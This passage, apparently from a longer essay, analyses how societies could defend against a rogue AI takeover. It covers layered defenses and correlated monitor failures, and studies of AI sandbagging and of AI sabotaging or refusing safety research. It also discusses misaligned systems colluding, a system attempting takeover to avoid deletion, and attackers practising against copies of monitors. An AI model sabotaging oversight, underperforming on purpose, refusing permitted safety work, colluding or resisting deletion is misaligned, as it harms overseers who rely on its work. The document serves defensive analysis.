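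| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Time, and officials who go along |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Access to people with enough power |
| Physical force | Depends on the case | Weapons, factories and fuel |
| Earning money and market position | Uncertain | A way to turn wealth into control |

Biology probably comes closest to being sufficient. A system that already had a pathogen might win large concessions just by threatening to release it.

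### Routes and layers

Suppose n routes would each be enough for a takeover, defenders block each one with probability p, and the rogue system tries them all. If the outcomes are independent, every route holds with probability

pⁿ

Five routes that each hold 95% of the time all hold only 77% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 95%.

| Chance that each route holds | All of 5 routes hold | All of 10 hold | All of 20 hold |
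|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Adding layers of protection to the same route helps defenders. If an attack has to get through three independent layers and each lets 20% of attacks through, only 0.8% get past all three. If five routes had one such layer each, all five would hold 33% of the time. With two layers each, they would all hold 82% of the time, and with three, 96%. Several mediocre layers on each route can therefore make up for having a moderate number of routes to defend.

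Uneven protection wastes much of this benefit. If four routes have three layers of defense each and the fifth has one, there is a 77% chance that all five hold. Making the first four impenetrable would raise that to only 80%, while adding a second layer to the fifth would raise it to 93%.

These figures assume that the rogue system survives every failed attempt. Often it wouldn't, because a failed attack can expose the attacker. If defenders block each of five routes 95% of the time, a system that can try all five succeeds 23% of the time. If each failure gives defenders an even chance of finding the system and shutting it down, it succeeds about 9% of the time, and if the first failure always ends it, 5%. Good detection therefore removes much of the advantage of having many routes. Failures may also come early, since otto.barten and Martin think a system that expects its developer to delete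 it might attempt a takeover that is unlikely to work, which would warn defenders about what a better system could try.

### An attacker who chooses where to press

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on whether the layers fail in the same circumstances. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than a single layer.

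An attacker makes this worse by seeking out those circumstances. The three layers above each let through 20% of attacks on average. Suppose each lets through 90% on the 5% of days when staff are away, such as holiday weekends, and about 16% on other days. Each layer's average is still 20%, but an attack on a random day now gets past all three about 4% of the time instead of 0.8%, and an attack on a holiday weekend gets past them 73% of the time. A more capable attacker is more likely to work out which days to choose.

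Defensive layers can share weaknesses other than staffing. Three monitoring programs may depend on the same administrator's password, or on models trained on much the same data. In the cyber range experiments, the attacker read the defender's new passwords in the network's own security monitoring software, so access to one layer helped it get through another.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven ways such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. They assessed alignment techniques, not defenses against an outside attacker, but their advice applies to both. A less reliable protection can add more safety than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. If a bank's AI monitor misses 10% of thefts, adding an identical monitor still leaves 10% undetected. Adding a manual check on paper that misses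 30%, for unrelated reasons, cuts undetected thefts to 3%.

otto.barten and Martin illustrate layered defense with a fictional logistics AI that hides its aims through every test before release. Network monitors then notice odd traffic, an independent watchdog notices that it is using too much computing power, and people shut it down. The defense works because the later monitors don't share the blind spots of the earlier tests. A system that knew about those monitors would try to keep its traffic and computing within normal limits, and the story doesn't test whether it could.

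### Byrnes's four reasons

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios, even powerful AGI with good aims would fail to stop an out-of-control one. An AI-generated abstract of his post lists four reasons: offense has the advantage over defense, people don't trust the good systems enough, resources are limited, and defenders have to prevent bad AGI from arising.

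Attackers have the advantage in some domains, but encryption heavily favors the defender, so the strength of the first reason depends on how exposed defenders are in their weakest domain that would be enough for a takeover. A comment by Max Ra on another of Byrnes's posts lists more general advantages. Out-of-control systems can steal, lie and cause disasters, and they don't have to coordinate among people who want different things. The events of 2026 support the point about coordination, since OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on a message board while the company's own teams failed to pass on what they had seen.

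Lack of trust matters most when the defenders' AI has to act quickly and forcefully. Few governments would let an AI system seize foreign servers on its own judgment. Trust matters much less for work that people can check, such as a proof about a program, and not at all for an air filter once someone has tested it. Defenders who prepare early need to trust their AI less than those who respond late.

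Limited resources are a weaker reason, at least at the start. Suppose a rogue system holds 1% of the world's resources and puts all of it into one route, while everyone else spreads the other 99% evenly over n routes. Defenders then outspend it on the route it picks by a factor of

99 / n

which is about 20 for five routes. If its better AI makes each of its dollars ten times as effective, they are still ahead by a factor of two, but they fall behind once there are ten routes. So the need to cover every route divides the defenders' advantage without necessarily canceling it. Defenders can also move engineers and computing power once they see where the attack is coming, though they can't move filters or masks as fast.

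If one route that is enough for a takeover stays open, the only remaining protection is to stop anyone from building a system that could use it. But prevention, like defense, can be undone by a single failure, because it has to work on every developer. If 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of such a system, the chance that none of them does in a given year is about 82%.

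Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three other remedies, which are stopping all AGI by force, building friendly AGI that people can't correct, and building a massive defense system after an AGI catastrophe, but he thinks none of them is likely to happen. His case against ordinary measures is strong if they have to solve the problems completely, but they can still be very useful if they lower the odds of a takeover or give people more time.

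### Plans that nobody has listed

These calculations cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. Demski argues against Buterin that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any on people's lists. Kokotajlo similarly fears that a stronger AI would think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed.

The possibility of an unlisted route can add more risk than all the listed routes combined. Suppose defenders would block each of five known routes 99% of the time, and there is a 30% chance that a sixth exists, which they would block half the time by luck. The possible sixth route lowers their chance of blocking every route from 95% to 81%. Perfecting the five known defenses would raise it only to 85%.

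Surprises like this have happened on a small scale. The Spectre flaws, for example, fell outside what seL4's proofs covered. No one knows how often such surprises would happen against a much stronger opponent, but defenders should expect more of them the longer the lag. Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's essay, thinks defenses like theirs would work against AGI but not against a system that innovates at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that would gain months to years.

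*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* draws the stronger conclusion that weak AI can't defend against strong AI. It argues that an attacker has to show that one vulnerability exists, while a defender has to show that none does. Both need to understand the same systems and search for the same flaws, so the defenders' AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. But the post allows that the defender may need a lower level of each capability, so its conclusion goes further than its argument. The cyber range experiments are also a small-scale counterexample, because alias2-mini could hardly attack anything but still closed the known weaknesses on a small network.

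The post, which its author calls "not well argued for", also contains the best reply to its own argument. Defenders can block whole categories of attack without understanding each attack. A proof that a program never writes outside its memory stops every attack that relies on such writes, including attacks nobody has invented. A defender preparing for unlisted plans should therefore prefer protections that cover a category, even when a narrower one works better against the most likely attack.

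Another reply is that even a clever plan has to work in the physical world. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes how his team studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

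The team did not find extinction physically impossible. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole planet too hot to live on. But an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had that aim, controlled the key physical systems, could both stay hidden and persuade people to help, and could carry on without people.

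Requirements shared by several routes help defenders, just as shared weaknesses help attackers. If five routes all require the system to stay hidden for a year, and defenders have an even chance of finding it in that time, they halve the danger on all five, and on any unlisted route with the same requirement.

However, a takeover requires less than extinction does. A system trying to take control can leave people alive to run the power stations, and it may not need to stay hidden if it can make a credible threat. The physical limits Vermeer describes are therefore better evidence against extinction than against a takeover.

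Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, argues that it seems fine for defenders to be six months behind, because a takeover and the building of broad physical infrastructure would both take years. This is convincing for a plan that needs new factories, which other people can see and copy or bomb. It is much less convincing for a plan that finds a new use for what already exists, such as stored warheads, working laboratories or hospital software, because that kind of surprise takes the least time to carry out.

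### When strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

In a July 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin put Wei Dai's version of the weakest-route argument to Buterin. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction and fears that a single technology favoring attackers could be enough for disaster. Buterin replied that one such domain doesn't decide the outcome, because domains that favor defenders can compensate. Cannons favored attackers and made castles obsolete, but he isn't sure that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

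His example is better evidence about the long run than about the transition. In 1453, Ottoman cannon helped breach the land walls of Constantinople, which had kept out besiegers for about a thousand years. Over the following century, engineers built low, thick, angled fortresses that could withstand cannon fire, but the Byzantine Empire had already fallen. Buterin likewise thinks technology may end up in a state that is reasonably good for defense, but that rapid jumps on the way there tempt people into opportunistic attacks. He is also open to slowing down particular sectors if defensive technology proves insufficient.

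Strong defence in one domain makes up for weak defence in another when an attack has to pass through both. A rogue AI that is very good at designing viruses but has no laboratory must still hack into an automated one or pay and persuade people to do the work. If the laboratory's software has no usable flaws, its staff check orders by phone and banks block the payments, the virus doesn't get made. Buterin says that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every doom scenario in which the AI hacks things. A nuclear force has similar protection, because an attacker has to succeed in several domains at once to disarm it.

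Strong defenses in one area can't make up for weak ones elsewhere if the attack bypasses them. Secure software, for example, can't slow the spread of a virus once someone releases it. Cleaner air and masks would help, but only if they were already in place. The same problem arises when the attacker has legitimate access, because an AI system that already runs the laboratory doesn't have to break into it.

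Wiblin adds that developers can fix a software flaw almost at once, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness that a pathogen exploits. Vaccines are a slow, indirect substitute. Buterin agrees that defending against an arbitrary plague is much harder than defending against a modified version of Covid-19. He thinks far better air cleaning might limit how fast any disease spreads, but wonders how people would defend themselves if an attacker used nanotechnology instead. A stronger defense elsewhere helps against irreversible harm only if it stops the attack before the release.

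## When the defenders' own AI is sabotaged, deceived or disloyal

A government could have defenses against every route to a takeover and still be exposed if the AI systems that designed them had left gaps on purpose. Abram Demski raises this objection to Buterin's list of protections. He points out that in *AI 2027*, AI develops all the defensive technology and the best systems belong to one coalition. Those systems could fail to produce a defense that would stop the takeover, or could produce a poor version of it.

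### Whether people would notice a missing defense

Davidson doubts that a system could do this without giving itself away. If it holds back an idea that it should have had, people may notice and train the habit out of it, perhaps removing its bad aims as well. Kokotajlo replies that omissions are easy to hide, because people rarely agree on what somebody ought to be doing. He argues that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would develop better ways of governing companies and lobby to make them mandatory. They do neither, but few people take this as proof of bad intent. A rogue system could likewise run many showy defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it.

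Davidson then proposes a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asks human experts for a separate list of 50. A great idea that only the experts had would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answers that outside experts could write such a list for OpenAI today, that the company might be pursuing none of their top ten ideas, and that nothing would come of it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society pressed it, and that a company's staff have that kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company whose whole staff distrusts the AI, but he had imagined one where the leaders trust it and a few junior employees are worried. Davidson admits that a company probably wouldn't put in this much effort.

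By the end they disagree mostly about whether anyone would run the test and act on it. Neither mentions that a system far ahead of the experts could match their whole list and still withhold its better ideas, so the comparison ensures only that the defenses are about as good as people could have planned alone. The company would also need a second panel of experts to interpret a gap between the lists. If that panel misses as many of the first panel's best ideas as the AI does, the AI's omissions are weak evidence that it is withholding ideas.

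### Evidence from sabotaged research

Nobody has tested this on defensive technology, but researchers have tested whether people can spot sabotaged AI safety research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten new projects honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a false conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors examined the records for up to 90 minutes each. They knew each record had an even chance of being sabotaged, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

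The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious only 59% of the time. Auditors fully identified an act of sabotage 17% of the time, and nobody even partially identified 16 of the 33 acts. If only 1% of real projects were sabotaged, about one in 60 flagged projects would actually be sabotaged.

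The strongest AI models probably did better than people, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage and GPT-6 Astra 26%. Across nine AI auditors, skill at identifying sabotage correlated strongly with general capability (0.84), and the weaker models did about as well as people or worse. Nine models are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that this kind of checking gets much worse when the auditor lags behind the leading models, as older models that are easier to trust do.

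Shenoy and colleagues also found that researchers who predicted the results of six of the projects beforehand got only about 40% of the points fully right. An unexpected result is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. The study is limited because a single person did all the sabotage and knew the honest results beforehand, which a real saboteur might not.

There is already some evidence of AI systems holding back. According to Shenoy and colleagues, OpenAI has documented cases in which its models withheld help from safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra also completed fewer coding tasks when they were framed as safety research than when otherwise matched tasks lacked that framing, and open refusals didn't explain most of the difference. This supports Davidson in one respect, because a comparison across many tasks revealed underperformance that a reader of any single record might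 have missed. However, the comparison would not have detected a system that did equally badly on both sets of tasks.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four earlier models, from 2025, simulated research work inside an AI company and found no sabotage. Two of the models often refused to do safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. An open refusal harms defenders less than hidden bad work, because they can give the refused task to someone else. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

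Some experimental evidence supports Davidson's hope that training can remove the problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to build models that hid some of their ability and another team to find them among honest models. The second team classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once it could also train them. But training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance in every model that was hiding ability. Defenders may therefore be able to remove deliberate underperformance without knowing which models have it.

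But the training has to use tasks on which the models are underperforming. Examples from tasks on which they were already doing their best didn't restore their performance on the others, so Davidson can't count on the training to generalize far. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers had built the underperformance in, which may have made it easier to remove. For an open problem such as detecting a rogue system, defenders would first need a good answer from someone other than the AI they are training. Human experts could supply some, which is another reason to keep paying people to do defensive research.

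### Tools that a rogue system supplies

Thane Ruthenis thinks no tool designed by a superintelligence would be safe to use, even one that came with a mathematical proof. The superintelligence could exploit bugs in the program that checks the proof, or flaws in human thinking that make people misunderstand what the tool does. He made this argument about tools meant to hold a superintelligence to a deal.

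Defenders can manage the risk of bugs by running several proof checkers that different teams wrote before the rogue system existed. Misunderstanding is harder to guard against, because a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and people have to understand that statement.

Ruthenis's claim is too strong as a general rule, because some answers, such as the factors of a large number, are easy to check no matter who supplied them. The claim is most convincing for the tools he had in mind, since nobody knows how to state "this system will keep its promise" in a form a computer can check.

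Physical equipment varies in the same way. A laboratory can test an air filter by blowing particles of many sizes through it and counting what comes out, and the result doesn't depend on who designed the filter. A medical test that misses only one virus is much harder to catch, because the laboratory would need to know which virus to try. Defenders should therefore be most willing to accept AI designs for equipment that works without identifying the threat.

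A second, independent developer could build whatever defenses the leading system leaves out, but Kokotajlo doubts that a suitable one would exist. Once the leading American companies have absorbed their competitors, the main alternative is the Chinese rival's AI. In his scenario that AI is also misaligned, because its developer raced just as hard, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. A government that wants an independent source of defenses may have to keep a second developer in business before it needs one.

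### Whether several misaligned systems would cooperate

Using AI from several independent developers helps only if their systems don't all fail together. Finnveden argues that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be able and willing to cooperate, overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". If an army bought AI from three companies so that no single system could command all its units, all three systems might still share an interest in removing the people in charge.

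GideonF, another commenter, replies that one of the systems might do better by siding with people. Instead of splitting all the resources that anyone will ever reach three ways, it could help humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of them. Davidson adds that a single defector could inform on all the rest. People can also back such a deal with legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. A system that breaks the law and lies to seize power gives its fellow plotters little reason to trust it, which is also why revolutionaries often turn on one another.

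How much would people have to offer? Suppose n systems plan to split everything equally and the plot has a chance p of paying out. If people offer one of them a share s and keep their promises with chance q, informing is the better choice when

q × s > p / n

With three systems, a 10% offer that people are certain to keep beats the plot only if the plot has less than a 30% chance of paying out. With ten systems, the same offer is better unless the plot is certain to succeed. A smaller offer can therefore break a larger conspiracy, as long as its members decide independently. The formula also assumes that a system values every extra share equally. Davidson points out that a system with modest wants would accept far less.

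Finnveden agrees that people should try to offer deals, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that they would make an adequate one, even if it would prevent a takeover. He adds that giving away most of the future would itself be a huge loss. Individuals might be able to offer money, but lasting legal rights would probably need a government. Once the systems were far more capable than people, people might be unable to tell which of them was lying about the others. Davidson thinks some evidence would still be clear, such as a system trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, but he accepts that plotters could choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain. By the end of the exchange, he concedes that superintelligent systems would become competent at making useful deals, while people might not.

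If people are the less reliable bargainers, they need to prepare, because an offer that a government publishes in advance and a court can enforce is easier to believe than one made during a crisis. Ruthenis's objection that people can't enforce such deals matters less when the system only has to hand over evidence, and does so before it is paid.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Demski thinks even hundreds of leading AI companies might not produce independent systems, because they would all use similar methods and data. Researchers can't yet measure whether AI systems share hidden aims, but they have measured whether the systems make the same errors.

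*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors grow more alike as capability rises. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor might therefore be too lenient toward a system that resembles it.

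The pattern continued in 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much evidence as

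n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For these three, that is 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

Copies of a single model are worse still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks. The overlap evidently depends on the models and the task, so a bank that wants a second opinion has to measure it instead of assuming that a different company's model will be independent enough.

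Nobody knows whether disloyalty would be as strongly correlated between models as mistakes are. If it were, two models would be much more likely to both be disloyal. Suppose two companies' models each have a 10% chance of being secretly disloyal. The chance that both are disloyal would be 1% if the two were independent, but about 6% with a correlation of 0.56.

A weaker model has some value as a second opinion because it fails on different questions from the leading models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of the leading models and those of five small open-weight models. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, but adding them to a panel of six leading models roughly doubled the independent evidence. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate of those tested, at 71%. On general questions,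 it was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the three best judges alone, at 93.3%. Human experts probably add more than weaker models, since their errors are less alike.

### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

A loyal, independent model can still have a weakness that ordinary tests don't show. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help, and other Go programs had it too.

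By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97% of games is about 600 points stronger than the opponent, but these opponents were far weaker than KataGo by any ordinary measure. The formula assumes that a single rating determines who wins. That assumption fails when one side has a blind spot that the other knows about. An estimate of how many rating points defenders can lag behind is therefore of little use against an attacker who has had time to find such a blind spot.

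KataGo's developer and others then tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs.

| Repair | Against the earlier attack or attacks | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the known attack | Never lost to the original opponent | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few percent of games | Lost up to 90% of games |
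| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original opponent | Lost 78% of games |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the program from the second row in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the program used more compute on each move. Still, training that opponent took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think a program trained against enough different attacks might become fully robust. None of the three repairs achieved full robustness, even though Go has narrow rules and the programs were already superhuman. The researchers expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks.

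Software shows a similar pattern. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents repaired programs while other agents attacked them. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The rounds came from continuing contests, so they aren't 117 separate tests. Still, they show that a fix for one attack often leaves others open.

A monitor's high average score doesn't show how it will do against an opponent who has studied it. The Go opponents learned by playing against a copy of the program that never changed. If a bank's screener ran on an open-weight model, a rogue system could download its own copy of the model and practice in the same way. Defenders who run their own copy for the sake of independence should therefore keep their modifications private, limit how often outsiders can test the system, and change it regularly. These steps don't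 make a weak model robust, but they give an attacker less to practice on.

Training for robustness lowers an AI system's performance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research group FAR.AI, calls this a "robustness tax". In 2022, an image classifier with leading guarantees against small, deliberate changes to a picture scored 84% on ordinary images, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached in 2018, about four years earlier. The post gave a 20% chance that people would solve the problem before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that they never would.

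It therefore favored designs that stay safe even when some of their models can be fooled. Older trusted models don't solve this problem, because an attacker can study them for longer. Fixed rules that no model can override work better. If a bank limits the transfers its AI can approve to a total of $1 million a day, and staff check the accounts by hand every week, an attacker who has completely fooled the AI can take at most $7 million between checks.

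## How many months of lag are tolerable

A society facing a rogue AI system has to limit the damage until it detects the problem, then hold out until it can respond, which takes longer if its own AI is behind. A few people have guessed how many months behind would be too many, mostly in short comments in online discussions. None of the guesses is based on measurements.

### Six months or three

The most direct disagreement came in the July 2025 LessWrong discussion of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected AI to be improving so fast by the time of a takeover that a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome. If the trustworthy AIs were that far behind, he wrote, "I fear that they'll lose". He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was speeding up its own development.

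He thinks at least one of those companies must have AI that people can trust, as well as stay close to the leader. He considers trustworthy AI unlikely in a race, and he expects alignment to delay companies by more than three months. A company that starts three months behind and then spends three more on alignment has trustworthy AI six months behind the leader, which is the lag he fears. On his assumptions, the three-month case is hopeful only if alignment takes less time or the leader slows down too. The alignment delays documented in 2026 were shorter than he expects.

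Davidson replied that six months "seems fine", because the physical build-up takes years, but he and Buterin never agreed on a number. He added that Buterin's view should make people much happier about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment, and is a reason to oppose merging every project into one.

Herd doubts that any estimate of the tolerable lag would hold for long. He expects the layered defenses of otto.barten and Martin to be a stopgap until AI becomes truly superhuman, though he thinks the months or years they gain could be crucial. Kokotajlo and Davidson estimate how far behind defenders can be, while Herd estimates how long such defenses would be worth having. If the leading system took three years to go from human level to far beyond it, the stopgap would last about three years. If faster AI research cut that time to six months, the stopgap would last about six months.

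Other published figures describe leads without estimating how large a lead defenders could survive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind it, a range that includes both of Kokotajlo's figures. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says only "a few months". Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that a lead that large by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Anthropic was comparing rival states, and it was arguing for tighter export controls.

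If capability doubles every four months, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is a factor of 8 to 64. If it doubles every two weeks, a lead of three months is also a factor of 64. The gap that Kokotajlo would find encouraging could therefore be as large, in capability, as the top of Anthropic's range.

### Comparing three lengths of time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a model that makes this disagreement easier to state. The two philosophers imagine that the first highly capable AI system tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The attack succeeds if

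time to attack < lag + time to defend

If both systems need the same time to become dangerous, that time cancels out because it adds equally to each side.

The same comparison works for people with weaker AI. Suppose a takeover needs T months of visible physical build-up, such as factories, power plants and drones. The defenders' AI reaches the level they need L months after the build-up starts, and they then take D months to respond. They are in time if

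L + D < T

Suppose the defenders' AI lags the leading system by six months (L = 6) and their response takes another six (D = 6). If the build-up to a takeover lasts 24 months (T = 24), the defenders are ready after 12 months, with 12 to spare. If it lasts three months, they are nine months late. Eliminating the lag alone wouldn't save them in that case, because the response takes longer than the whole build-up. A faster response alone wouldn't either, because their AI arrives three months after the takeover is complete.

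The tolerable lag is T minus D. The actual lag has to be shorter than the figure shown in the table, where "none" means defenders are late even with AI as good as the attacker's.

| Length of the build-up (T) | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 6 months | Response takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 23 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 6 months | None |
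| 3 months | 2 months | None | None |

Davidson's six-month lag leaves defenders plenty of time if a takeover takes two years and a response takes six months. But slow construction delays defenders too. If they need 18 months to fit filters in buildings and replace vulnerable equipment, a six-month lag is too long. His argument works better when defenders can respond by destroying something, since an air force can bomb a factory much faster than anyone can build it, and doesn't need the latest AI.

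Kokotajlo's figures fit the middle of the table, where the build-up takes a year and the response takes six months. A six-month lag just fails there, and a three-month lag leaves three months to spare. He didn't derive his figures this way, because he was thinking about how fast capability would grow. But the speed of AI also affects this calculation. Suppose AI makes both sides build three times as fast. The 24-month build-up then takes 8 months and the six-month response takes 2, so the tolerable lag falls from 18 months to 6. If both sides build six times as fast, it falls to 3 months. If Kokotajlo and Davidson expect AI to speed up the work by different amounts, they could agree on how much work a takeover requires and still disagree about whether a six-month lag is tolerable.

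Forecasts of AI's physical abilities differ by decades. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI able to sustain itself without people is more likely than not within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He bases this on his reporting about self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, which took longer than people expected. If Lee is right, a rogue system will depend on human workers for a long time, which supports Davidson's argument. But it could still take power by paying or threatening them. Lee's forecast is therefore better evidence about when AI could take over without needing people than about when it could take over at all.

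The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did in August 1949, but it did not come to dominate its rival in that time. This was partly because of restraint, but also because the country had few bombs for most of that period. Davidson's point is that a leader that has to turn knowledge into weapons can lose much of its head start while it builds them. A rogue system that can use existing weapons doesn't have this problem.

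Because T is uncertain, its spread matters as well as its average. Suppose L is 6 months with a standard deviation of 2, D is 6 with a standard deviation of 3, and T is 24 with a standard deviation of 6, all following a bell curve. Defenders then act in time in about 96% of cases. If the standard deviation of T is 12 instead, that falls to 83%, even though the average takeover still takes two years.

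Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also get a rough answer just by ranking the lag, the time to attack and the time to defend by length. The attacker always wins if either the lag or the time to defend is longer than the time to attack. In their example, someone who expects the lag to be months, and attacks and defenses to take days, would put the attacker's chance of winning at 92% or more. The probabilities in that example are only illustrative, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward thinking that the lag and the time to defend are both likely to exceed the time to attack.

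### What divides the estimates

| Issue | Kokotajlo | Davidson | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | So fast that six months is too long | Doesn't dispute this in the exchange | Moderate |
| Length of a takeover | Short enough for a lead of months to matter | Years | Could be short, because weapons favor attackers |
| Preparation | Could work, but probably won't be ready | Can happen during the build-up | Worth doing, to gain time |
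| Trustworthy AI at a leading company | Unlikely in a race | One laboratory might be enough | Promising methods with a low alignment tax |
| Concentration of power | Rivals will probably have merged or failed | A reason to oppose a single project | A few trustworthy holders are safer than many |

Preparation affects the outcome most when a takeover is fast. Kokotajlo agrees that people will have more time to build defenses if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. But he challenged Buterin to write a scenario in which they succeed. He predicted that Buterin would find nobody able to build the necessary tools before 2028, and that by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

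Partial preparation helps less than it might seem. Suppose L and D are 6 and T is 3. If defenders finish four months of the work in advance, D falls to 2, but they are still five months late because the rest of the work has to wait for better AI. They escape the lag only if they finish the job beforehand, like a city that has already installed its air filters, or if the remaining work doesn't need the better AI.

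The number of trustworthy companies also matters. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, each additional defender is another opponent the attacker has to beat in time, and the attacker may have to divide its resources among them. If five companies each have an independent 8% chance of being ready, the chance that at least one is ready is 34%. But a ready company protects people only if its AI is trustworthy. If each company also has a 10% chance of having a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one is both ready and trustworthy is only about 4%. If both chances were 50%, it would be 76%. These figures would be lower if the companies used similar methods, because they would tend to fail together.

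Kokotajlo expects the leading company to absorb its competitors, which would leave no independent AI to be three or six months behind. His pessimism about power therefore doesn't depend on how many months of lag are tolerable. He accepts that the United States could build up its military in a way that would survive one company's AI turning out to be disloyal. He doesn't expect it to, because that would slow the race with China, leaders would already have decided that the AI was loyal, and the AI would be very good at persuading them. By autumn 2026, no company had absorbed its competitors, and several companies' best public models were still about equally capable.

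Davidson and Buterin would both keep AI projects separate so that the lag stays tolerable. Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Herd, by contrast, prefers fewer holders of powerful AI. His post *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that the least bad option is for a sufficiently trustworthy power structure to control AI that follows instructions. A reply below the post, apparently also by Herd, says that a balance among 100 holders of such AI would be too unstable to last more than a few years, because destroying things is easier than protecting them and an attacker could stay hidden or frame a rival.

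These positions are closer than they look. Herd admits that centralized power could also end in permanent dictatorship, and Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that one dominant AI project isn't the only path. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern the development of advanced AI together, which he compares to the UN Security Council, and he thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. Such an agreement could limit the lead itself, so it would matter less whether people guessed the tolerable lag correctly.

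### Takeovers without a visible build-up

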